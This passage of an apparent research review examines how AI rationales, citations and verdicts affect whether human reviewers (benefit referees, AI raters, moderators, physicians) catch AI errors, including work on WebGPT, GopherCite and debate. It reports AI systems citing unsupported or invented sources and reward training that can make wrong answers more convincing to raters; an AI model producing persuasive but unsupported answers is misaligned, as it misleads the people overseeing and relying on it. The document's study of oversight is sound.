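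This difference matters for rules because many contain both kinds of test. A reviewer can tell from the file whether a debt is more than four years old. Deciding whether the housekeeper showed substantial disregard for her employer's interests is closer to the subjective criteria, where a fluent argument had more influence.

Screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal were also more likely to override them, especially when they had a rationale. Lane and colleagues suggest this could reflect scepticism or a search for grounds to disagree. The doubt may have preceded the clicking, as it may have preceded the hovering in Ding and colleagues' data.

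Later versions of the research examined the quality of the decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a conference paper by the same team covering 3,002 decisions, reports that AI made screeners 19 percentage points more likely to reach the AI's verdict. Screeners made better decisions with either kind of AI help than without it, but recommendations with rationales led to no better decisions than recommendations alone. Screeners were most likely to follow a rationale when it was persuasive and consistent across the criteria, which suggests that they took coherence as a sign of correctness.

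The newest version reports worse results for rationales. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), it finds that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, including when an independent expert panel thought it deserved to advance. The researchers say rationales suppressed "productive overrides", when a person correctly goes against the AI, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

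A productive override here is a detected error, so the claim is that rationales lower D. Neither Wright nor *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the technology firm Okoone, gives the size of the drop. Okoone does report that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% when they had no AI. A manager who tracked only agreement with the tool would therefore have missed the effect.

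The benchmark was also only the judgement of four experts, according to Okoone, so an evaluator's "error" is a disagreement with them about which ideas looked promising, and some of those disagreements would be reasonable. The pull towards rejection should still concern agencies, because the drafts that most harm the people agencies serve are often refusals with reasons attached, like the housekeeper's.

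### Results that point the other way

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023), Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a research game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, though they saved time and often improved accuracy. Irons and colleagues' figures would produce roughly this pattern with a mostly reliable AI, because people would accept some additional wrong answers but stop rejecting a larger number of correct ones.

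Other results are less settled than they first appeared. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes revisions to a study by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, originally called *The Persuasion Paradox*. People caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In August 2026 the researchers changed the title and reported that the differences between their four kinds of support just missed statistical significance (p = .055). A gap that large could still be real, but it is weak evidence on its own.

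Removing the AI's recommendation isn't a sure remedy either. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation relied less on the AI when it was wrong. But they erred on 41% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 18% for people who saw a recommendation. A third design, which laid out the evidence for each possible answer, lowered that error rate to 24%. People shown Irons's passages had a milder form of the same problem, rejecting 16% of right answers.

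*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people given evidence instead of a recommendation made no better decisions than people with other kinds of AI help or none. The AI may have been too weak to help much, since 44% of the people working without it outperformed it.

### Which side a rule citation falls on

None of these experiments varied whether people saw a rule. But a rule citation can resemble either a source passage or an AI explanation, depending on what the reviewer sees.

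The full text of NRS 612.385, shown beside the housekeeper's file, resembles one of Irons's passages. The legislature wrote it, it is neutral on her case, and the referee can read it and reach a conclusion. A draft with only "denied under NRS 612.385" leaves out the text the referee would need to read. If the citation has any effect before someone looks it up, it probably works more like an explanation, by giving the impression that somebody has already done the checking. In Irons's experiment, that impression raised people's trust in the AI behind the answer.

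Quoting the rule should therefore help reviewers most when the cited rule doesn't support the claim. If the draft cited NRS 612.383 for misconduct in general and showed its text, a reviewer could spot the mismatch as easily as Alberta in place of Scotland.

Misapplied rules are harder to catch because a rule doesn't contain the answer the way a news article does. The housekeeper's case is more like the synthesised answers, for which passages had no clear advantage over the full text.

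The search method also affects which passage the reviewer sees. Irons and colleagues searched for paragraphs that matched the wording of the AI's answer, whether or not the answer was right. In a short article, a search about the study's location will probably find the real location even if the answer names the wrong one. In a whole legal code, a search based on a mistaken draft is likely to return the rule the draft relied on. The housekeeper's draft is about misconduct, so the search would find the misconduct section and could easily miss the decisions that require an element of wrongfulness. The referee would see a genuine quotation, but of a rule selected by the draft's mistake. Searching from the hearing transcript instead might find the competing authorities, though nobody in these studies tried it.

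A quoted rule also usually appears below a verdict, and the tutoring study suggests that supporting text placed there does little to weaken the verdict's influence. Showing referees the testimony and the relevant law first, and the AI's recommendation only after they form a view, would be closer to what worked for Irons's participants. Referees would probably reject more sound drafts, as people with passages did. Rejecting a sound draft mostly means that the referee has to write the ruling by hand, whereas signing a wrong denial harms the housekeeper.

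## Sources shown to people who rate AI answers

A referee who signs a bad denial harms one worker, but a mistake by people paid to rate AI answers can spread much further, because developers use their ratings to train and test models. In a common method, raters compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then trains the AI to write answers that the reward model scores highly, or has the AI write dozens of answers and keeps the one with the best score. If raters keep missing an error, the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that contain it, so training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing. When raters miss errors during testing, the model looks more accurate than it is.

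Raters miss errors partly because checking facts is slow. OpenAI and DeepMind tried to speed this up by having the AI supply sources. Researchers at Google DeepMind later measured how different kinds of help affect raters' accuracy.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser. It copied passages from the pages it visited and wrote an answer that cited them. Raters could compare the answer with the passages instead of doing their own research. Nakano and colleagues argued that it is easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. They also expected raters to agree more often, because the task is easier to define.

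Citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, and Nakano and colleagues warned that automation bias could lead users to rely on those answers too much. Later experiments on trust have given this worry some support, though the effect of random citations was weak. Training also rewarded the model for finding references that raters would find convincing, whether or not they fairly represented the evidence. Nakano and colleagues noticed early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. When they asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

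*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, describes GopherCite, a similar system from DeepMind. It backed each answer with a single quotation, and software allowed it to quote only text that appeared in the source.

Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. Under their instructions, the quotation had to convince them that the whole answer was true, and an answer they knew to be false did not count as supported. Answers from GopherCite's best versions met both criteria on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation.

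But a supported answer can be false, as Menick and colleagues warned. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters marked 59.3% of its answers as plausible and supported. When raters instead compared the same answers, without the quotations, against a list of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, which they do in the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

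Only 22.4% of the answers were truthful. Even if raters approved all of those, at least 36.9% of the answers earned both marks despite being untruthful, which is more than three in five of the answers they approved. The quotations may not have fooled the raters, whose comments suggest they knew that nobody grows wings. Raters seem to have applied a looser standard for "supported" than the instructions set. A reward model trained on their marks would still learn to approve such answers.

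The format also made some true answers hard to give. Few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a system that must quote something has little to quote for the right answer. Menick and colleagues give the example of a claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which no short passage could establish. Selective quotations were also hard for raters and the reward model to detect. The reward model was given only the quotation, to match what people saw, so a passage that left out an important exception in the next sentence could look as good as a fair one. The housekeeper's draft has a similar weakness, because the statute it quotes supports its statement of the rule but not the denial.

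Both teams suggested debate as a possible remedy. One AI argues for an answer and another argues against it, so each has a reason to expose the other's selective quotations. Neither team reported an experiment comparing raters' accuracy with and without sources.

### Ten ways to help a rater

A few years later, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a comparison for *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They recruited people online to judge whether single sentences from real answers by the Gemini chatbot were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each of the 1,918 sentences, and the majority label served as the right answer. Raters could search the web whether or not they had help from an AI.

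The AI assistant split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web and picked out word-for-word quotations. It then explained what the quotations implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

On the full set, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters without help 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident and sending the other 280 sentences to people. They mainly wanted to know what kind of help the assistant should give people on these sentences,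 which it judged less accurately than they did.

The raters worked in ten groups of about 72. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results with the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, sometimes with the quotations. The last group saw a debate: two full outputs side by side, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was not.

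The table gives the share of correct answers on the 280 sentences for five of the groups. Figures marked "about" are rounded in the paper or calculated from its other results.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | About 71% | About 64% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
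| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | About 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | About 69% | About 59% |

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved scores over no help, by six percentage points. One caption in the paper gives the unaided score as 69.3%, which would make the gain four points, but the paper's other figures fit 67.3%.

The result is promising but not firm. Its p-value was .023, and the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. A strict correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below about .006. The quotations also did significantly better than the debate and a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other six displays.

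Search results alone made little difference, so the AI's selection of quotations appears to have been the useful part. Raters took longer with every kind of help than with none, and longest with search results alone. In the CSIRO experiment, by contrast, passages were quicker to use than the full article. DeepMind's raters could also search the web, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have led them to open the linked pages more often.

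### When the AI was wrong

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. On sentences the AI misjudged, raters' accuracy fell from 61.5% without help to about 45%. Because there were only two possible answers, answering correctly on these sentences meant rejecting the AI's verdict, so the raters' error detection rate, D, was also about 45%. The instructions described the assistant as still learning, and every screen carried a warning that its output could be misleading.

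A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also significantly lowered accuracy on these sentences. A verdict alone had no significant effect, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from combining a verdict with something else. The distinction is less clear than that suggests, because at least one of the displays without a significant effect had an estimated effect almost as large as that of the verdict with a confidence score.

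The quotations did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong, but each group gave fewer than 500 ratings on those sentences, so a drop of three or four points could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether its quotations were fair. The AI may often have found good evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case hiding the conclusion would help. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how raters cope when the quotation itself misleads them, as in the housekeeper's case.

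The AI was also wrong on about 40% of these 280 sentences. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate AI, the fuller display would lead to more right answers than quotations alone once the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time. Like the explanations in the CSIRO experiment, the fuller display would then lead to more right answers while letting more of the AI's errors through.

Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate overreliance on the AI. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to the hourly rate, for raters who got at least 80% right. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI had misjudged from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger reward reduced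 overreliance in their mazes, where anyone who makes the effort can trace a path. More effort may not settle a disputed fact, and raters who try harder may just read a persuasive explanation more carefully.

### What debate added

The debate did not significantly change raters' accuracy overall, on sentences the AI got right, or on sentences it got wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the model to argue for a side. The two sides also never answered each other, so neither could expose the other's selective quotations, even though debate had been suggested for that purpose.

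This seems to conflict with the German experiment, where arguments for and against several provisions helped people overcome the AI's mistakes, but the baseline there was a single suggestion rather than no AI help. In the equivalent comparison, DeepMind's raters also did better with the debate than with the one-sided display when the AI was wrong, by about 59% to 45%. When the AI was right, they did much worse with the debate, by about 69% to 86%, whereas the loss in Germany was under five points.

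Raters' prior knowledge could explain part of that difference. Earlier studies that Jain and colleagues review found that debate helps when the AI has information that the person judging lacks, and does little otherwise. A German user with no legal training learns something from an argument about incitement to hatred, whereas DeepMind's raters could look up the facts themselves. A referee is somewhere between the two, and debate might help a referee most when the provision is unfamiliar, though no study has tested this.

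### Practised raters

Unaided raters from the same pool did better in a later wave of the DeepMind experiment. They judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, up from 67.3%.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters. The fullest display, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a significant drop. The same display without confidence had no significant effect. Less practised raters had scored 69.8% with the fullest display. Practice had raised unaided accuracy by almost seven points, but it seems to have done little for people who saw the AI's conclusions.

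The change also affects how much of the study's best result can be attributed to the quotations. When the researchers kept the AI's confident verdicts and used majority votes from raters with quotations for the rest, the verdicts were correct for 91.3% of the sentences. With votes from unaided raters instead, the figure was 89.3%. However, the raters with quotations came from a follow-up open to people who had taken part before, while the unaided votes came from the first wave. When practised raters supplied both sets of votes, the figures were 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without.

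Practice may not be the whole explanation. The researchers did not assign practice at random, and the people who kept coming back may have been more able or more motivated from the start. The later raters also worked through the full set of sentences, on which the AI was right almost nine times in ten, while raters in the earlier comparison saw only sentences on which the AI was less sure. The later raters therefore had more reason to trust the AI on a difficult sentence, which may be part of why the fuller display did harm.

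Even so, experienced reviewers should be cautious about AI help that has been shown to work for beginners. A reviewer who already knows a rule gains little from seeing it quoted, but can still make a mistake by deferring to a wrong conclusion. This fits the earlier evidence that wrong suggestions did the California caseworkers most harm on easy questions, and that written reasons may have narrowed the trained tutors' advantage.

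The raters had only hours of experience, gained on a crowdsourcing site. A referee with 20 years in the job might resist a bad verdict better than they did, or might have become used to signing drafts. Experience also varies by topic. A referee may know the misconduct section by heart but never have seen the provision on seasonal workers, so the text of a rule could help in one appeal and be unnecessary in the next. An office would also have to retest any form of AI help as its staff gained experience, because a trial with new recruits could overstate the benefit.

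### Classifiers that name the rule

Content moderators' work is closer to a referee's, because they compare posts with a written policy. Until recently, the software that helped them was not given that policy. Developers trained a classifier on thousands of labelled posts to distinguish allowed posts from prohibited ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely available models that take a developer's policy and a piece of content as input, and return a decision with the reasoning behind it. The developer can change the policy by editing its text. OpenAI has also released ready-made policies to protect teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods.

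The developer's setup determines whether the output names a particular rule. In an example from UC San Diego, the policy requires the model to report both whether a request is a violation and which category it falls under, so a request for a secret key is labeled "secrets". The Mozilla.ai documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a version that ends its reply with only "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", though its reasoning may still mention a rule.

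A classifier can name the wrong rule even when it is right that a post should come down. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger of the two models, when given several policies at once, matched the expert labels on all of them in only 46.3% of cases. A case counts as a failure if the model gets even one policy wrong, so most of its individual decisions could still be correct. OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can include hallucinated language that does not reflect the policy it was given, so a moderator who trusted that reasoning could cite a clause that does not exist.

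Choosing the right rule remains difficult for newer systems. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested whether two of them, Jev and Laya, could tell violations from acceptable posts and identify the rule involved. Jev was consistently better at selecting the exact rule, but neither was close to perfect, and Laya often detected violations in general more than violations of a specific rule. Giving Jev similar past cases improved its rule selection by 5 to 22 points across three evaluations.

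The kind of rule can matter as well. *Watch Your Language* (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5, now a very old model, could state which community rules a comment broke. It was more likely to name rules that forbid something (87%) than rules that prescribe something (77%) or govern formatting (71%). Moderators who looked only at the rules it named would be more likely to make errors of omission by missing violations of the other two kinds.

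The clause a model cites may not have decided the outcome. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out that a moderation policy is only one of several sets of instructions a model receives, and that its developer's instructions are meant to take priority. A model might therefore remove a post because of its built-in caution and then attribute the decision to the community's rules. They conclude that such models should only assist people, since a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. It therefore matters whether moderators notice when the model has picked the wrong clause.

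### The missing test with moderators

Researchers often assume that citing a specific policy clause will help reviewers. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), Kath, Badhe and colleagues say that models can highlight the relevant clauses for human reviewers, which spares them from matching a post to a complicated policy. They note that one such system gave inconsistent final verdicts but was good at defining key terms and finding the problematic part of a post. Their discussion of human review gives no figures for how many of a model's mistakes reviewers catch.

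*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) distinguishes three jobs for a model: making the decision itself, spotting human raters' errors, and assisting raters while they decide. A cited clause could matter mainly in the third. But there is no known experiment in which moderators saw the same verdict with and without the clause behind it. OpenAI's published tests of gpt-oss-safeguard compare the models' output with expert labels and do not include people using that output.

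If the DeepMind results carry over, a highlighted clause without a verdict would help less experienced moderators, but a clause with a verdict attached would lead moderators to rely too much on the verdict. The comparison is loose, because a clause that bans harassment does not settle whether a sarcastic reply is harassment.

Moderation would be a good place to test this because posts are short, the policy is already written, and a moderator can judge dozens of posts in a session. Researchers could give some moderators only the policy, others the policy with a clause highlighted, others a verdict, and the rest a verdict with the clause it's based on. The planted errors should include clauses that almost apply, which did the most harm in Germany, as well as clauses that plainly don't.

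The researchers would also have to score the verdict and the clause separately. A moderator who removes a threatening post under the spam rule has reached the right verdict but cited the wrong clause, so a user who appeals will be arguing against the wrong rule. The labels used for scoring should come from people who have not seen the classifier's choice of clause. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. If experts saw the model's clause before judging a post and agreed with it too readily, training on their labels would reward the model for its mistakes.

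## Prescribing alerts and clinical advice with references

The Australian study *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) had 120 medical students order medicines using software that gave safety alerts, some of them wrong. The students could open a drug reference at any time, and the study recorded how often they did. No experiment has recorded how often moderators open the policy behind an AI's verdict, but the drug reference's entries work much like rules, because each sets out when a medicine is unsafe and the student has to apply that to a patient.

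### Right alerts, false alarms and missing alerts

The students were in the last two years of their degrees. They worked through nine invented cases, each with a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe. In every case one medicine was clearly unsafe for that patient and the others were safe. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine hazards potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

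In three of the cases, the software correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. In each of another three, it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one. In the remaining three, the students knew they had no alerts. Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert. The reference was the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard source for Australian doctors, and students could open the relevant entry directly from an alert.

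| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions that students would otherwise have written. Compared with having no software, wrong alerts made students more likely to write dangerous prescriptions, and false alarms made them almost nine times as likely to leave out a safe medicine. The paper describes these increases as 28.7% and 56.9%, but they are percentage points.

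Interrupting the students or giving them longer lists had no detectable effect on automation bias. The long and short cases may have been too similar in difficulty to show an effect of length, since students without alerts missed about half of the hazards in both.

### What the students opened

For *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), the same team left out the cases with interruptions and compared the errors with a log of which reference entries each student had opened. The table uses the counts in Lyell (2019) and the symbols introduced earlier. The first row is a baseline without software.

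| Situation | Opened the relevant entry (c) | Avoided the error after opening it (d1) | Avoided the error without opening it (d0) | Avoided the error overall (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe medicine, no alerts in use | 47.1% | 64.6% | 42.5% | 52.9% |
| Unsafe medicine, alert missing | 15.4% | 54.1% | 17.2% | 22.9% |
| Safe medicine, false alarm | 48.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% | 35.2% |

The values of d1 and d0 happen to be the same for missing alerts as for false alarms, so students caught more of the false alarms only because they opened the relevant entry three times as often. An alarm directs the reader to an entry, but a missing alert gives them no reason to look anything up. Similarly, a draft's citations give a referee no reason to look for a statute that the draft leaves out.

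Reduced checking also seems to explain only part of the software's effect. If only the checking rate had changed, falling from 47.1% to 15.4%, students would still have avoided about 46% of the unsafe prescriptions, but they avoided 23%. Most of the additional loss came from students who did not open the reference entry, whose detection rate fell from 42.5% to 17.2%. Part of that fall may reflect a change in who skipped the entry. Some students probably skipped it without alerts because they already knew the medicine, and the alerts would have added students who would otherwise have looked it up.

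### Looking but not seeing

Of the students who opened an entry that contradicted a false alarm, 45.9% still followed the alarm. Researchers call it "looking but not seeing" when a person has the decisive information on the screen and still makes the error. Lyell and a pharmacist had checked in advance that the entries contained clear and sufficient information to identify the errors.

One explanation, from the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, is that people who already have an automated answer open the source but put less mental effort into working out what it means for the case. The viewing times give this some support, since students who obeyed a false alarm had spent 23.6% of their time on the reference, compared with 29.7% for those who didn't. The team had also found that students who missed an unsafe medicine put less mental effort into the task. But it found no such difference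 for false alarms, so reduced effort may not be the full explanation.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with automation. Students find it hard to apply a general warning to a particular patient, with or without an alert. Without alerts, 35.4% of students who opened the entry for the unsafe medicine still prescribed it. When the software missed the hazard, the figure was 45.9%, but this is based on only 37 cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

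A false alarm resembles a misgrounded citation, because the source does not support the claim. That ought to be one of the easier errors to catch by checking, yet students who opened the entry behind a false alarm detected the error only 54% of the time. If every student had opened the entry, and the students who had skipped it did as well as the others, the overall detection rate would have risen from 35% to 54%. Students would still have obeyed almost half of the false alarms. A citation makes the source easier to find, but the reader still has to understand it and apply it to the case.

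Quoting the decisive sentence might work better than linking to a whole entry, but Lyell and colleagues did not test that. Every student had the reference, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Unlike doctors in a hospital, the students had no time limit and no real patients. The alerts were also wrong in half of the cases that had them, and doctors using more reliable software would have less reason to check it.

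### Experienced and trained doctors

Students may be easier to mislead than qualified doctors, but experience is not a reliable defence. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, mentioned earlier, the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the 27 participants worked with a simulated AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. They saw no references, so the result concerns only the influence of the AI's suggestion. It also doesn't show how they would have done on the same images without AI.

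Training in the weaknesses of AI has not removed the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

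Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians offered flawed advice got the first-choice diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the flawed advice may therefore have been larger.

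The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm from relying on AI as limited because it comes from single studies or weak designs. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

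### How often medical citations hold up

Neither Dratsch nor Qazi tested whether references would have helped. Many clinical tools now supply them. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, provides sources with every answer, according to its chief executive (cited in Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). US rules on clinical software take into account whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's advice. That review is of little use if the sources don't support the advice.

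The best-known test of whether language models' citations support their answers is SourceCheckup, an automated method that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that, in their results, 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. GPT-4o is now an old model, but later audits have also found serious problems.

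*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested newer models on unsolved questions in biomedical research. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, except those from GLM-5.1, which mostly invented the registration numbers of clinical trials. But of 4,649 citations to real sources, only 37.4% fully supported the claim, while 46.7% supported it in part and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%. The questions were unusually hard, so these rates probably overstate the problem for routine advice, but they suggest that checking whether a paper exists will catch a shrinking share of bad citations.

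The public sees similar problems in ordinary search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. Google answered 96.4% of them with an AI Overview, a summary above the usual links. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice. Overviews lacked citations more often on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%).

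The audits count different things (whole responses, statements or single citations), so their percentages can't show whether models are improving. Agnoli and colleagues also relied on an automated classifier, which agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. Most of its mistakes came from being too strict, and the researchers adjusted their estimate to allow for that.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. This may help explain why a model would cite a source that doesn't support its claim, and it makes a citation weak evidence that the model used the passage.

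Quotations solve only part of the problem. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 24.9% of the time, largely because it miscopied the text. Claude Opus 5 copied accurately but often quoted too little context to establish the claim. Software like the Los Angeles court assistant's can fix copying errors by pasting in the original text, but it can't supply the missing context.

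Doctors may not look closely enough to notice these faults. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands described checking an AI's references by looking at the source's reliability and methods. This gave them a sense of security. But a citation to a respected journal doesn't establish that the article supports the claim.

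*When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that an ordinary reference list often shows only that a source exists, not that it supports the specific claim or suits the person's situation. The audits above mainly test whether sources support the claims, so they reveal little about misapplied rules.

### Physicians who judged the sources themselves

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries responded to an AI tool called CORA. CORA searches a library of clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and links its answers to the sources it finds.

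Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, marked whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. The instructions, repeated above every rating, were to judge the support separately from whether CORA was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts let us separate the 644 decisions where CORA was right from the 92 where it was wrong.

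| | Physicians right before seeing CORA | Physicians right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong | 52% | 34% |

The error detection rate, D, was therefore at least 34%. It may have been higher, because a physician could reject CORA's answer and choose another wrong one. In 44 of the 92 decisions, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and none of these decisions ended with the right answer.

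In the other 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA. Whether they kept their answer depended heavily on how they judged the sources. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did.

The same pattern appeared when CORA was right and the physician had been wrong. Physicians switched to the right answer in 76.9% of the cases where they saw support for it, but in only 34.0% of those where they didn't. Poor citations therefore seem to have helped physicians resist bad advice, but also led them to reject good advice.

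Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so their results don't establish that convincing citations caused physicians to abandon right answers. A physician whom CORA had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously, despite the instructions. Confusing questions may also have led to both wrong answers and mistaken judgements of the sources. Because every physician saw sources, the study also can't show whether D would have been higher or lower without them.

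Physicians also had to rate every source, so the checking rate was probably much higher than it would be in a clinic. The results are therefore closer to d1, and they suggest that physicians miss many errors even when they look at the sources carefully.

Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and a majority found that the sources supported CORA's answer on 80.2% of them. CORA was right on 92.9% of the supported answers and 65.8% of the others. Someone who accepted every supported answer and rejected the rest would have caught about 13 of CORA's 24 errors, but would also have rejected 25 right answers. The other 11 errors were in answers that most of the physicians judged to be supported, so catching them required knowledge beyond what those physicians found in the sources.

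CORA's answers were more likely to be right when their sources supported them. Agnoli and colleagues found no such relationship for Google's overviews. The contrast is probably partly due to the sources. CORA searched a medical library, whereas Google's overviews drew on the open web and relied heavily on commercial health sites, and a statement can match its source and still be wrong if the source is wrong. CORA's questions also had a single best answer, while Google's were often long and open-ended.

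The physicians used a version of CORA built on Llama 4 Scout, an older model. In separate tests without physicians, searching the library improved weak models much more than strong ones. Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.5%, while GPT-5's rose only from 92.7% to 93.0%. With a strong model, then, the main benefit of the sources has to come from how the reader uses them.

Other evaluations of clinical tools provide less evidence about error detection. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* reports a pilot in which 29 physicians and medical students rated a clinical assistant highly for saving time and supporting decisions, but the researchers did not independently verify its answers. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found one study of a system that retrieved documents before answering. Retrieval made the system more usable but no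 more accurate.

Some evidence also favours explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats for a model's explanations in radiology. Physicians were better at identifying and correcting the model's errors when it explained the reasoning behind a diagnosis. This conflicts with most of the experiments on rationales described earlier. Radiologists can check an explanation against the case and their years of training, which may make flaws in the reasoning easier to see. But a rationale is different from a guideline citation, so citations may not have the same effect.

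### Following a guideline and catching an error

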